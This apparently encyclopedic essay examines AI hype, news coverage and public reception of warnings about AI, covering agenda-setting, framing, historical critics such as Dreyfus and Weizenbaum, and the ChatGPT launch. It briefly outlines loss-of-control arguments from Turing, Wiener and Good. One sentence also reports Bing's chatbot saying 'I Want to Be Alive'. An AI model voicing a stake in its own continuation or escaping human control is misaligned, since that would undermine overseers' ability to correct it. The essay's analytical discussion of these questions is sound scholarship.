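# AI hype, the media and the public reception of warnings about AI

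## What would it mean for a warning about AI to go unheard?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field of computing that builds machines for tasks such as writing, translating, recognising images and programming. Public interest in it rose sharply after November 2022, when the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT, a program that answers typed questions in ordinary prose. Companies have since promoted AI to customers and investors, and journalists have covered the products and the firms behind them. Meanwhile, researchers, campaigners and some of the companies' own executives have warned that AI is dangerous, or soon will be. Some of them feel ignored, and one possible explanation is that enthusiasm for AI draws attention away from their warnings. Whether it does depends on what they are warning about and what counts as listening.

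### Hype and two kinds of cautionary message

Hype means public claims about a technology's power or value that go beyond the evidence and help to attract money, users and attention. Some scholars define it more widely. An essay published by 4S, the Society for Social Studies of Science, includes collective frenzy and strong emotional response in the definition. The narrower definition is better for asking how hype affects the public mood, because the wider one already includes that mood. A claim that goes beyond the evidence can still come true later, so calling it hype is a judgment about the evidence at the time. Hype also doesn't require a lie. *Social Dynamics of Expectations and Expertise*, an article on AI in humanitarian work, describes public talk that blurs what AI achieves now with what it could do in future, and argues that this encourages people to join AI projects.

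Two kinds of message seem to counter hype. Capability scepticism is the view that AI can do less than its promoters say, and a risk warning is a claim that AI is or will be dangerous, whether through present harms or future catastrophe. People who deliver either tend to get called critics of AI, but they relate to hype very differently. A sceptic who denies that a company's model reasons like an expert contradicts what the company says about it. Someone who warns of catastrophe has no such disagreement with the company. The argument for existential risk (the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control) is roughly that companies will build systems more capable than people and nobody knows how to keep such systems under control, so people may lose control for good. Promoters assert the first premise but deny or pass over the second. A reader who believed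 all the hype would therefore already accept one of the two premises behind the warning. A reader convinced by the sceptic would see little to be alarmed about.

Newspaper coverage from just before ChatGPT shows how caution about AI hype can also make warnings about AI harder to hear. Lilla Vicsek, a professor at Corvinus University of Budapest, and her team analysed articles on AI published in *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal* in the year before the breakthrough of generative AI, which produces text and images. According to the university's *Media hype or scepticism shapes AI's future as much as the technology* (2026), most of the coverage was restrained and often sceptical, focusing on AI's limits and unfulfilled promises. The tone was noticeably warmer when an article quoted only a company representative on the company's own product. Articles rarely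 mentioned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, and those that did typically presented it as unrealistic or exaggerated. This coverage would have suited readers who doubted AI's capabilities, but it put anyone warning about superintelligence at a disadvantage, because the papers tended to treat the possibility of such AI as hype.

Warnings about present harms are different again, since many of them are about what AI does badly. In the Dutch child-benefits scandal, tax officials relied on risk-scoring software and wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) cite it in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* among the problems that investigative journalists helped to expose. Officials who believe the hype about such software are more likely to trust it when they shouldn't, so here capability sceptics and people who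 warn of harm both oppose the hype.

### Four ways a warning can fail

A warning about AI can fail because news outlets do not report it, or because people hear it and do not believe it. People may also believe it but rank AI well below rents, wages and hospitals. The warning then fails because AI lacks salience, which is the importance people give an issue relative to others, as distinct from what they believe about it. Or people may believe the warning and rank it high, but neither they nor their government act on it.

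A hypothetical example with made-up numbers shows why it matters which of these has happened. A researcher at an AI company publishes a warning that operators could lose control of the next generation of models. The table tracks 100 adults from that day on.

| Stage | People who remain | People lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| The researcher publishes the warning | 100 | – |
| News of it reaches them | 60 | 40 |
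| They believe it | 36 | 24 |
| They put AI among the two or three problems the government should tackle first | 9 | 27 |
| They do something, such as write to a representative or change their vote | 3 | 6 |

The researcher, who sees only three letters, may well conclude that nobody heard the warning, but 60 of the 100 people heard it and most of them agreed with it. Two accurate polls could give different impressions of the response. If a pollster asked the 60 whether they believed the warning, a clear majority would say yes. If another asked all 100 to name the country's most pressing problems, nine would include AI.

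The last figure is the product of the shares, 100 × 0.60 × 0.60 × 0.25 × 0.33, which is about 3. If every outlet had carried the story and all 100 people had seen it, the number who acted would have risen from 3 to 5, with the other shares unchanged. If coverage had stayed the same but half of the believers, rather than a quarter, had treated the matter as important, 6 people would have acted. So the complaint that the media ignored the warning could be true for 40 people in 100, but full coverage would still achieve less than a change in priorities among people who already agree.

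In practice, many people have a view of AI before any particular warning reaches them, and wider coverage might reach the people least inclined to believe it. The shares also affect one another, since heavy coverage can make an issue seem important. Government action doesn't always depend on public concern either. A minister persuaded by a few advisers can propose a law that hardly any voters have asked for, and a government may do nothing even when most people are worried.

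### Agenda-setting and framing

Agenda-setting is the influence of news coverage on which issues people think are important. The classic test is *The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (1972), for which McCombs and Shaw interviewed 100 voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, during the 1968 US presidential campaign. None had definitely decided how to vote. McCombs and Shaw asked each voter to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. They also coded the political content of nine news sources that together supplied nearly all the town's political news, and classed each item as major or minor by its length and position. Voters' emphasis on the main issues had a correlation of 0.967 with the emphasis in major news items, where 1 would be a perfect match.

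That number is less impressive than it looks. It compares voters as a group with the media as a group over a short list of issues (five in the paper's breakdown, from foreign policy to civil rights), and a handful of points can line up easily. McCombs and Shaw acknowledged that the correlations did not prove agenda-setting. They answered the objection that voters and journalists might simply be reacting to the same events by saying that few voters saw national politics except through the news. Their better evidence comes from the 45 voters who leaned towards a candidate. If people attend mainly to news about their own side, their priorities should match that news best, but in 18 of 24 comparisons these voters' priorities more closely matched the news as a whole.

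McCombs and Shaw took their hypothesis from the political scientist Bernard Cohen, who had written that the press may often fail to tell people what to think but is "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". This makes the third kind of failure especially important for warnings. If a newspaper reports a warning accurately but only once, on an inside page, its readers may believe every word and still infer from the placement that the matter isn't urgent.

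Allaham and colleagues used a language model to identify the harms described in 31,252 English-language articles about AI, published by news sites in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. Socioeconomic and environmental risks, such as lost jobs and energy use, were the most common. Risks from people's interactions with AI systems, such as relying on them too much, got far less attention. If agenda-setting works for AI as it seemed to in Chapel Hill, readers should come to consider the first group more important than the second. The study didn't test this prediction, because it measured articles and not readers' opinions. It also missed a great many articles behind paywalls.

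Framing is the choice of which aspects of a subject to stress, which suggests what the problem is and who should solve it. According to Entman's *Framing* (1993), a frame can define a problem, diagnose its cause, pass moral judgement and suggest a remedy. (Entman uses "salience" to mean how noticeable or memorable a piece of information is within a text, whereas McCombs and Shaw use it to mean the importance of an issue.) His best-known illustration comes from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, who asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease that would otherwise kill 600. When one programme was described as saving 200 people for certain, 72 percent chose it over a gamble with the same average result, but only 22 percent chose it when the description said that 400 would die.

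The American articles that Allaham and colleagues studied show how this might work for AI. Right-leaning outlets gave most prominence to malicious use, and left-leaning outlets to socioeconomic and environmental harm. In Entman's terms, the first emphasis treats criminals and hostile states as the cause and suggests security measures as the remedy, while the second treats employers and technology firms as the cause and suggests labour or environmental law. Readers of the two kinds of outlet may agree that AI is dangerous but want quite different things done about it.

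What a frame leaves out can matter as much as what it includes. Entman writes that before the Gulf War of 1991, American news offered two remedies for Iraq's invasion of Kuwait, either war soon or sanctions first with war likely later. The coverage left out negotiation, so few people heard the case for it, few supported it, and politicians felt no pressure to consider it. A proposal to stop building more powerful AI could also go unheard if coverage assumes that development will continue and discusses only how to do it safely. Entman cautions, however, that finding a frame in a text does not show that it influenced anyone, because people also bring their own ideas to what they read.

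### Promises that act in the present

The sociology of expectations is the study of how promises about a technology's future shape investment, policy and research in the present. Researchers in the field set aside whether a forecast will come true. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, describe this as a shift from looking into the future to looking at it, as something people use now to raise money, coordinate work and manage uncertainty. Promises matter most before a product has shown its worth, when investors have nothing else to judge it by. Brown and Michael borrow from the sociologist Harro van Lente the idea that a technological promise is a kind of tacit contract, which draws attention, guides effort and makes action legitimate. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, call hype "performative" in this sense. Their example, taken from Borup, Brown and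 colleagues (2006), in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology*, is investment in a technology because of its expected returns.

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, applies this approach to two essays published within weeks of each other in late 2024: *The Intelligence Age* by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei, the head of its rival Anthropic. Barkett argues that both essays use the same basic rhetorical strategy to build a shared vision of the future around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, argues in *The AGI Mythology* that the promise of transforming society is central to the companies' pitch to investors.

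If this is right, hype can keep people from acting on a warning even when they believe it. Once investors have paid for data centres and governments have built plans around the growth they expect, acting on a warning means giving something up. Memories of earlier hype may also affect whether people believe a warning. Brown and Michael studied hopes for transplanting animal organs into people and found that those involved judged new promises by recalling what had become of old ones. Someone who remembers AI promises that came to nothing has grounds to doubt the next promise, and may also doubt a warning based on the same forecast.

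### How alarm grows or fades

The social amplification of risk is the theory that media, institutions and social contacts raise or lower public concern about a hazard, whatever its measured size. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why some hazards that experts rate as minor cause enormous public reactions. The radiation released in the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was unlikely to kill anyone, but the accident brought stricter regulation, reduced the operation of reactors worldwide and hardened opposition to nuclear power. Concern can also fall short of the danger, as in their examples of indoor radon, smoking and driving without a seat belt. They do not treat the public as simply mistaken in such cases, because people also care about things that a count of expected deaths leaves out, such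 as whether they chose the risk and whether anyone is managing it competently.

Information about a hazard travels like a radio signal through "stations", which include scientists, public agencies, the news media, activist groups and circles of friends. Each station strengthens some parts of the message and weakens others. This filtering can start before a journalist is involved. In 1984 the US Environmental Protection Agency was under public pressure over food and water contaminated with a pesticide called EDB. It concentrated on those two routes of exposure, although it knew that leaded petrol was also a significant source. The public therefore heard about food and water from the start, but not about the air. An AI company makes a similar choice if it tests whether its models can help with weapons but never tests how they affect jobs.

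Kasperson and colleagues divide the process within each station into seven steps, from filtering a signal, through drawing inferences and attaching values to it, to forming an intention and acting. The four failures in the invented example follow the same sequence in less detail. The example leaves out the step in which people check what they have heard with those around them. Kasperson and colleagues called all this a "fledgling conceptual framework", and it is better at describing an alarm afterwards than at predicting one.

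People judge a message together with its source, so a warning from a group of Nobel laureates gets attention that an industry press release would not. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field who had just left Google and who later won a Nobel Prize, as well as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. Hinton's name should have amplified the message. The effect of the other two is harder to judge, because a nuclear company that vouches for its own reactor is plainly serving itself, while an AI company that calls its own technology dangerous might seem either candid or boastful.

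Concern about AI also does not rise or fall everywhere at once. Audétat (2022) set out in *Promising Technosciences in the Economy of Attention* to explain why pessimistic stories about AI and disruption had done so well in the competition for attention. But in the year before the generative AI boom, the three American dailies in Vicsek's study mostly played down the largest of those fears.

### From ChatGPT to late 2026

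OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. In February 2023 Altman published a statement on planning for AGI, and in March an open letter asked AI laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. The statement on extinction followed in May, and in November the British government held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. In the autumn of 2024 Altman and Amodei published essays on AI's future benefits. The summit series reached Paris in February 2025 under a new title, the AI Action Summit. Another open letter, in October 2025, called for a ban on developing superintelligence. In September 2026 a researcher's resignation brought talk of human extinction into the main news.

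## How were critics received in earlier periods of enthusiasm for AI?

Researchers made large promises for AI in the 1950s and 1960s, and by the early 1970s some funders had lost patience. Interest recovered in the early 1980s, when companies began to sell AI software, and fell again from about 1987 in what researchers call an AI winter. During these decades, some critics doubted AI's capabilities and others warned of its dangers, and the two groups did not always get the same reception.

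### The perceptron

In the summer of 1958 Frank Rosenblatt, a psychologist at the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory, introduced a machine called the perceptron. It was an early neural network, a set of simple connected units, loosely modelled on nerve cells, that learns from wrong answers by adjusting the strength of its connections. In the laboratory's own magazine, Rosenblatt (1958) described it as a machine that "senses, recognizes, remembers, and responds like the human mind". *The New York Times* reported that the US Navy, which funded the work, expected a computer that would walk, talk and be conscious of its own existence. A few days later the paper ran a second story, headlined "Electronic 'Brain' Teaches Itself". According to Smithsonian magazine's *In the Early Days of Machine Learning*, the machine was a room-sized grid of 400 light sensors for sorting images.

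Rosenblatt's own article was as bold as the headlines, so the journalists did not invent the enthusiasm. He could also be careful. *Perceptron* (Dobson and Mosteirin, 2025) reprints an interview in which he said that the machine was incapable of love, hope and despair, and a 1960 remark describing the work as the study of signal networks whose nodes function somewhat like biological neurons. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru, quoted by Nielsen in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*, has complained that news organisations hype AI during "AI summers" without looking up what they printed decades ago. The perceptron stories are an example of that earlier coverage.

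The most effective critics of the perceptron, an early neural network, were rivals within AI. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology favoured symbolic AI, in which programmers write knowledge down as symbols and rules. In 1969 they published a mathematical study of what simple perceptrons could not compute. Olazaran (1991), in *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research*, describes a controversy that was settled against neural networks in the late 1960s and reopened twenty years later. The field's official history held that the critics had shown the approach to be a dead end. In a later article, Olazaran argues that this version owed much to the rise of symbolic AI, whose researchers had their own funding and authority to protect. The critics' view prevailed for two decades, but they were wrong about where the approach could lead, since today's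 language models are neural networks.

### Dreyfus and his opponents

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus came to AI through his brother, a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. Brey (2001) recounts that RAND hired Dreyfus to evaluate an AI programme led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders. *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (Dreyfus, 1965) began with four predictions Simon made in 1957. Simon said that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

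Dreyfus compared the claims made for AI with the results. Newell, Simon and a colleague had announced a chess program in 1958, and in its last official game, in 1960, a ten-year-old novice beat it in 35 moves. In between, a philosopher told a conference that machines could already play a good game. Another leading researcher praised a geometry program for finding a proof that the greatest mathematicians of 2,000 years had missed, but Dreyfus traced the proof to Pappus, who wrote in about AD 300. He blamed the press and some of the researchers for the false impression these claims gave. He saw the same pattern of early success followed by unexpected difficulty in machine translation, on which five US government agencies had spent about $16 million in ten years. He concluded from these failures, and from an argument about how people think, that some kinds of intelligent behaviour were beyond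 any digital computer.

According to the encyclopaedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence*, Paul Armer of RAND had expected an impartial critic and held back Dreyfus's paper. Armer eventually decided that disliking its conclusion was no reason to suppress it, and the paper sold very well.

Papert (1968) replied for the field in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. He called Dreyfus's paper irresponsible and its facts "almost always wrong", and noted with relish that a computer had beaten Dreyfus at chess while the paper was in press. Papert also made some good arguments among the insults. He pointed out that Dreyfus relied on early work and took the failure of one method as proof that no method would succeed. Dreyfus also drew conclusions about all digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without considering what a computer a million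 times larger might do.

IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, 30 years after Simon's deadline. Dreyfus had been right to doubt the timetable, but Papert was also right that a missed deadline was little evidence of the limits of computers. Papert was exasperated that so many people praised Dreyfus. Some had told Papert that refuting the charges against Simon was pointless, since other researchers really had made false claims. Dreyfus had plenty of readers outside the field he was criticising while that field was still confident.

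### The Lighthill report

In 1972 Sir James Lighthill, a mathematician known for his work on fluids, reported on AI to the Science Research Council, the main funder of university science in Britain. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he presented his survey as a lay person's view after two months of reading and talking to researchers. According to the Royal Society's *Brain boxes* (2025), he saw real gains in factory automation and in the use of computers to study psychology and the nervous system, but was dismissive of "pure" research into AI.

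The council published the survey in 1973 with comments from other scientists, including Donald Michie, a leading British AI researcher (*Lighthill Report*, 1973). John McCarthy of Stanford University, who had given the field its name, observed in his *Review of "Artificial Intelligence"* that Lighthill had mentioned many authors but no specific papers.

Many accounts treat the Lighthill report as a major cause of the sharp slowdown in British AI research that followed, but the funding council had doubts before Lighthill reported. Agar (2020) shows in *What is science for?* that the council had steered his supposedly independent inquiry at the outset, and the Royal Society adds that the council was worried about costs. Nobody can say how much it would have cut without him. Lighthill, a respected scientist, may have given officials reasons for a decision they were already inclined to make.

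### Weizenbaum's alarm

In *ELIZA* (1966), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described a program that held typed conversations in the manner of a psychotherapist. It searched the user's sentence for a keyword, split the sentence around it and fitted the pieces into a stock reply. A rule for "I am", for example, could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?", and the same rule worked for any words after "I am". Weizenbaum chose therapy because a therapist can plausibly seem to know nothing. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the question has a purpose, so the user supplies the understanding. Weizenbaum started out trying to dispel the illusion that the program understood, and he hoped that explaining how it worked would be enough.

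Joseph Weizenbaum recalled that his secretary, who had watched him build the ELIZA program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it (Berry and Ciston, *Weizenbaum's secretary*, 2024). According to the University of St Andrews' teaching notes *Joseph Weizenbaum*, therapists suggested automated therapy and some people thought ELIZA had solved the problem of understanding language. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later named this tendency to see a mind in simple software the "ELIZA effect" (Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans, *Method, Mind, and Morality*, 2026). Weizenbaum's evidence for it was a few striking incidents, and he did not measure how common such reactions were.

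Joseph Weizenbaum's alarm led him to write *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) describes the book's subject as the immorality of giving computers tasks that only people ought to do. Weizenbaum feared that patients who received therapy from a machine would come to see themselves as objects. He also expected governments to use speech recognition to listen in on telephone calls.

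Some AI researchers reacted strongly to Weizenbaum's book. McCarthy's draft review linked it to the politics of the "new left" and to quarrels over appointments at MIT. Weizenbaum (1976), in *A Response to John McCarthy*, compared the "new left" label to calling someone a "commie". McCarthy (1976), in *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, conceded that he might have to cut the sentence and proposed a public debate. He was worried about calls to restrict research, and asked how a graduate student could be sure of avoiding work that Weizenbaum would consider obscene. Other researchers were milder. Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, thought the book a useful challenge to "sharpen our moral criteria". Ben Kuipers (1976), in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book*, praised McCarthy's review but found important concerns beneath Weizenbaum's "harsh and sometimes shrill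 accusations".

Several critics of Weizenbaum's book attacked a claim that he said he had not made. McCarthy listed as its first main point that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as people. Weizenbaum replied by quoting a passage in which he saw "no way to put a bound" on the intelligence a computer could in principle attain. The geneticist Joshua Lederberg also thought Weizenbaum was predicting that machines would never match human imagination. In *Weizenbaum book* (1976), Lederberg admitted that the field's prophecies of the 1950s had been "simply wrong", but accused Weizenbaum of obscurantism about the brain. The confusion was partly Weizenbaum's fault, because he also argued that a computer's intelligence would always be alien to some human concerns. It mattered because progress in AI would refute the claim that computers cannot match people, but would make a warning about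 surveillance more urgent.

Weizenbaum kept his platform when enthusiasm returned. In the 1980s Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who had co-founded two AI companies, and the writer Pamela McCorduck published a book urging Americans to join a computer revolution. The New York Review of Books printed Weizenbaum's scathing review of it, followed by an exchange among the three. McCarthy was still arguing with Weizenbaum in 1986.

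### Turing and Wiener

Weizenbaum worried mostly about how people would use computers. The fear that machines might take control is older than the term "artificial intelligence". ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026) traces it to the British mathematician Alan Turing, who predicted in 1951 that machines would eventually take control from people, and to the American mathematician Norbert Wiener. In *Science* in 1960, Wiener argued that a machine might act too fast for its operators to stop it, so they should be sure that the purpose they gave it was the one they really wanted.

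A few specialists discussed the matter. Arthur Samuel of IBM, who had written a program that learned to play draughts, published a rebuttal of Wiener in the same journal that year, arguing that a machine has no will of its own and only carries out its programmers' intentions. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing during the war, argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design still better machines, and that it would be the last invention people needed to make if it was docile enough to remain under control. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, quoted both Turing and Wiener in his book *Human Compatible* (2019).

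Wiener himself accepted some of the promoters' claims. In 1959 he told a gathering of philosophers that chess machines could answer a master's moves correctly into the middle game. Dreyfus blamed inflated reports about Newell and Simon's program for Wiener's claim. Papert, who agreed with Dreyfus about very little, titled one section of his reply "Norbert Wiener Exaggerates". Wiener's argument about purposes does not depend on how well computers played chess in 1959, but a reader who trusted Dreyfus would have had reason to think the danger remote.

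### Thirty years of *The New York Times*

The evidence for these cases comes largely from letters, recollections and polemics, but *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Fast and Horvitz, 2016) provides quantitative data. Fast and Horvitz extracted over 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot" from more than three million articles published in *The New York Times* between 1986 and 2016. Three paid online workers rated each paragraph's relevance to AI and its optimism on five-point scales, and marked whether it expressed particular hopes or concerns, such as better healthcare or loss of control. Fast and Horvitz then grouped the relevant paragraphs by article and year.

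Over the period, optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one. The share of the newspaper's articles that discussed AI fell after 1987, reached its lowest point in 1995 and climbed steeply from late 2009. Concern about lack of progress peaked in 1988, early in the AI winter. But the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control was more than three times as high in the later years as in the 1980s. Fast and Horvitz found a similar trend in posts on the discussion site Reddit from 2010 to 2015.

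The tripling is based on few mentions, since the workers marked loss of control only 231 times in 30 years. Fast and Horvitz counted a concern if even one of the three workers marked it, and when they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the labels were wrong. They also treated the newspaper as a proxy for public opinion, though neither its journalists nor Reddit's users are representative of the public.

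For earlier decades, Fast and Horvitz had only article summaries. Forty of the summaries from 1956 to 1986 mentioned AI, the first in 1977, and the first article with concerns about AI taking jobs appeared in the early 1980s. The search terms miss the 1958 stories about an "electronic brain", so the count is a poor guide to what the newspaper covered before the field's name became familiar. It is therefore weak evidence that the press ignored Turing and Wiener.

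### Is there a pattern?

Warnings about loss of control assume, as AI's promoters do, that AI will become powerful. When the promoters' promises fail, one might therefore expect people to listen more to those who doubt AI's capabilities and less to those who warn of its risks.

There is reasonable evidence that critics gained a hearing when AI disappointed. Lighthill reported after the predictions of the 1950s had failed, and complaints in *The New York Times* about slow progress peaked as the boom of the 1980s collapsed. But critics also found an audience during periods of enthusiasm. Dreyfus had readers in the 1960s, and Weizenbaum attacked the enthusiasts of the 1980s in a leading magazine. A slump seems to have helped sceptics mainly to persuade the people who controlled budgets.

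The second half of the claim is much weaker. Fear of losing control grew along with coverage of AI after 2009, but this does not show that it fell during the preceding slump. The figures for the late 1980s are too small to reveal a fall, since mentions averaged fewer than eight a year and most probably came in the later years. Turing and Wiener had little public attention to lose. Weizenbaum's book came out three years after the Lighthill report and got a great deal of attention, perhaps because most of the harms he described did not require machines much cleverer than those that already existed.

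A handful of cases can't settle how critics were generally received. Historians remember these critics because somebody answered them, so a list of famous critics leaves out those whom everybody ignored. Lighthill influenced one country's research budget, and Fast and Horvitz studied one newspaper. The claim that sceptics get a hearing during AI winters is also partly circular, because people identify those winters partly by funding cuts and disappointed press coverage, which are themselves signs that sceptics were getting a hearing.

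## How do companies and technology journalism build enthusiasm for AI products?

In 1958, newspaper reporters covering the perceptron relied on its inventor and on the US Navy, which was paying for it. Reporters still learn about most new AI systems from the people who build them. But a company can now also release a product directly to the public and pay for publicity that the press doesn't provide.

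### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI did very little to promote ChatGPT when it launched in November 2022. Sam Altman announced it in a short Twitter thread that called it "an early demo" with many limitations (Willison, 2025). In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) offered it free as a "research preview" and asked users for feedback. Many employees didn't notice the launch, according to an account quoted by Willison (2023). Some who knew about it bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, but ChatGPT had a million users within five days.

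ChatGPT's users advertised it by sharing its answers. John Schulman, one of the researchers behind it, remembered his Twitter feed filling up with screenshots. These were free demonstrations of the product, though probably flattering ones, since people are more likely to post an answer that amazes them than a dull one.

The Tow Center, which studies digital journalism at Columbia University, measured how quickly news coverage of ChatGPT grew by searching Media Cloud, a database of online news, and an archive of television broadcasts. Columbia Journalism Review's *How the media is covering ChatGPT* reported the results in 2023, about six months after the launch. Online coverage did not increase much until January and February 2023, around the time that the website BuzzFeed announced it would use ChatGPT to create content, Microsoft put a chatbot based on it into the search engine Bing, and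 Google announced a rival called Bard. Television stations began to run stories about chatbots almost daily in the same period. Within six months, ChatGPT was getting about as much coverage as cryptocurrency had in 2021, when the price of Bitcoin peaked more than a decade after Bitcoin first appeared. ChatGPT also got much more coverage than virtual reality and deepfakes.

A million people had tried ChatGPT weeks before online coverage took off, so journalists did not create the first wave of enthusiasm. Coverage increased sharply when large companies began to announce their own products. The Tow Center's data can't show that these announcements caused the increase, because ChatGPT use was growing in the same months and Google's response to a new competitor was newsworthy in itself. The data also measure only the volume of coverage, so a headline about whether ChatGPT could replace humans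 counts as much as an admiring review.

The business channel CNBC covered ChatGPT more than any other channel in the data, and business channels as a group covered chatbots more than CNN, Fox News and MSNBC did. Many of their viewers are investors who want to know which companies will profit, so these channels have a reason to report every launch, whether or not the coverage pleases the company. Jenna Burrell of the research institute Data & Society suggested another reason ChatGPT got so much attention, which is that it had direct implications for journalists' own work.

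### Early access

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to anyone, but when Microsoft launched Bing's chatbot in February 2023, it at first gave access only to a small group of testers that included journalists. A reporter with early access can publish a detailed account while interest is highest, and has some reason to stay on good terms with the company that gave it.

Companies can't count on favourable coverage, however. Kevin Roose of *The New York Times* wrote after his first tests that Bing had replaced Google as his favourite search engine. About a week later, the newspaper published his long exchange with Bing's chatbot under a headline taken from one of its answers, "I Want to Be Alive". The Tow Center's article cites that headline as an example of alarmist coverage.

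A company has more control when it publishes results for a model that nobody outside the company can use, because reporters can repeat or ignore the results but can't check them.

### Whom reporters ask

Four years before ChatGPT's release, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen analysed eight months of reporting on AI in six mainstream British outlets for *An Industry-Led Debate* (2018). They found that nearly 60 percent of the articles were about an industry product, initiative or announcement. The products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots, and about one article in eight mentioned the entrepreneur Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's press release *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018).

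A third of the sources came from industry, and most of these were chief executives or other senior managers. Industry sources were nearly twice as numerous as those from universities and six times as numerous as those from government. The press release gives the figure as a third of articles, but Nielsen, a co-author of the study, describes it as a third of the unique sources. The difference matters because a share of sources doesn't show how many articles relied on industry alone.

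An article about a product need not praise it, so the content of the articles is better evidence of a problem than their subject. Brennen and colleagues found that journalists presented AI as a competent answer to problems as different as cancer and coffee delivery, and rarely asked whether it was the best answer. In a companion analysis, the same team argued that British coverage led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a set of technologies that together could solve almost any problem. A reader who sees a story about a cancer scanner one day and a talking phone the next may well think both are the work of one thing called AI, although the two systems have little in common.

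Brennen linked this reliance on industry to cuts in specialist reporting, including science and technology journalism. When a general reporter has to cover a new model by the afternoon, the company has already supplied an explanation, test scores, a quotable executive and a picture. An independent test takes days and needs someone who knows how to run it. By then fewer people are searching for the model's name, and many news sites depend on search engines for readers. Paris Martineau, then a technology reporter at The Information, told the Tow Center that "breathless" coverage was a symptom of collapsing advertising revenue, shrinking newsrooms and the pursuit of web traffic. Subramaniam Vincent, who directs a journalism ethics programme at Santa Clara University, said in the same article that coverage tends to follow what companies say their technology will do.

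News outlets also tend to stop covering an AI product after its launch. Marisa Porto, a professor of journalism at the University of North Carolina, complained in Straight Arrow's *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* that reporters seldom go back to check whether a product worked, whether people adopted it or what it cost them. By the time anyone could answer those questions, the newsroom has moved on to another launch.

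### Simon's account

Felix Simon, who studies AI and the news at the University of Oxford, told the Tow Center in 2023 that coverage of new technology follows a cycle. A new technology arrives with promises. Coverage then splits into two extremes, with some reports announcing the end of an industry or of democracy and others announcing a utopia. After a few months, journalists turn to what the technology actually does, and the excitement cools.

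Simon's account to Straight Arrow in 2026 was less hopeful. He said reporters still tended to accept developers' claims without serious scrutiny, and concentrated on big model releases while underestimating the effects AI already has. The two accounts are consistent if each major release restarts the cycle before coverage has calmed much. That would also explain why the Tow Center saw little sign of cooling in 2023. Simon was describing a tendency he had noticed, and did not say how many claims reporters had checked.

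AI has improved so much since 2022 that a reporter who dismissed everything OpenAI said about AI's future would have badly misled readers. But when nobody checks the company's claims, readers can't tell the sound ones from the inflated ones, because the same executives are quoted in support of both.

### How a claim spreads

Once one outlet has a story, others repeat it. Charlie Warzel, a staff writer at The Atlantic, told Straight Arrow that journalists swarm around a subject because social media posts make them feel that the whole world is discussing it. Much of the repetition also comes from routine republishing. Fortune runs articles from Bloomberg, and local stations carry reports by NPR, the American public radio network. Someone who finds the same claim in three places may mistake it for three independent reports.

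A claim can also lose its qualifications when it is republished. Nielsen's complaint first appeared under a headline that described news coverage as "often uncritical". Nieman Lab, a Harvard website about journalism, published a version titled *How uncritical news coverage feeds the AI hype machine* (Nielsen, 2024), which omitted "often" and changed "hype" to "hype machine".

Audiences may trust commentators in newsletters and podcasts more than they trust a company or a newspaper. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, accuses the podcaster Rob Wiblin and others of repeating the advertising points of billion-dollar companies. It criticizes claims that Anthropic published about a model it had not released. The post's explanation, that Anthropic wanted to impress investors before selling shares to the public, is a guess. But the complaint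 about repetition would hold even if every claim were true, because commentators without access to the model could not add to the evidence.

Social media companies also help build this enthusiasm. Porto pointed out that Google and Meta, which both sell AI products, can change what people see on their sites, and so what the public talks about.

### Paying for enthusiasm

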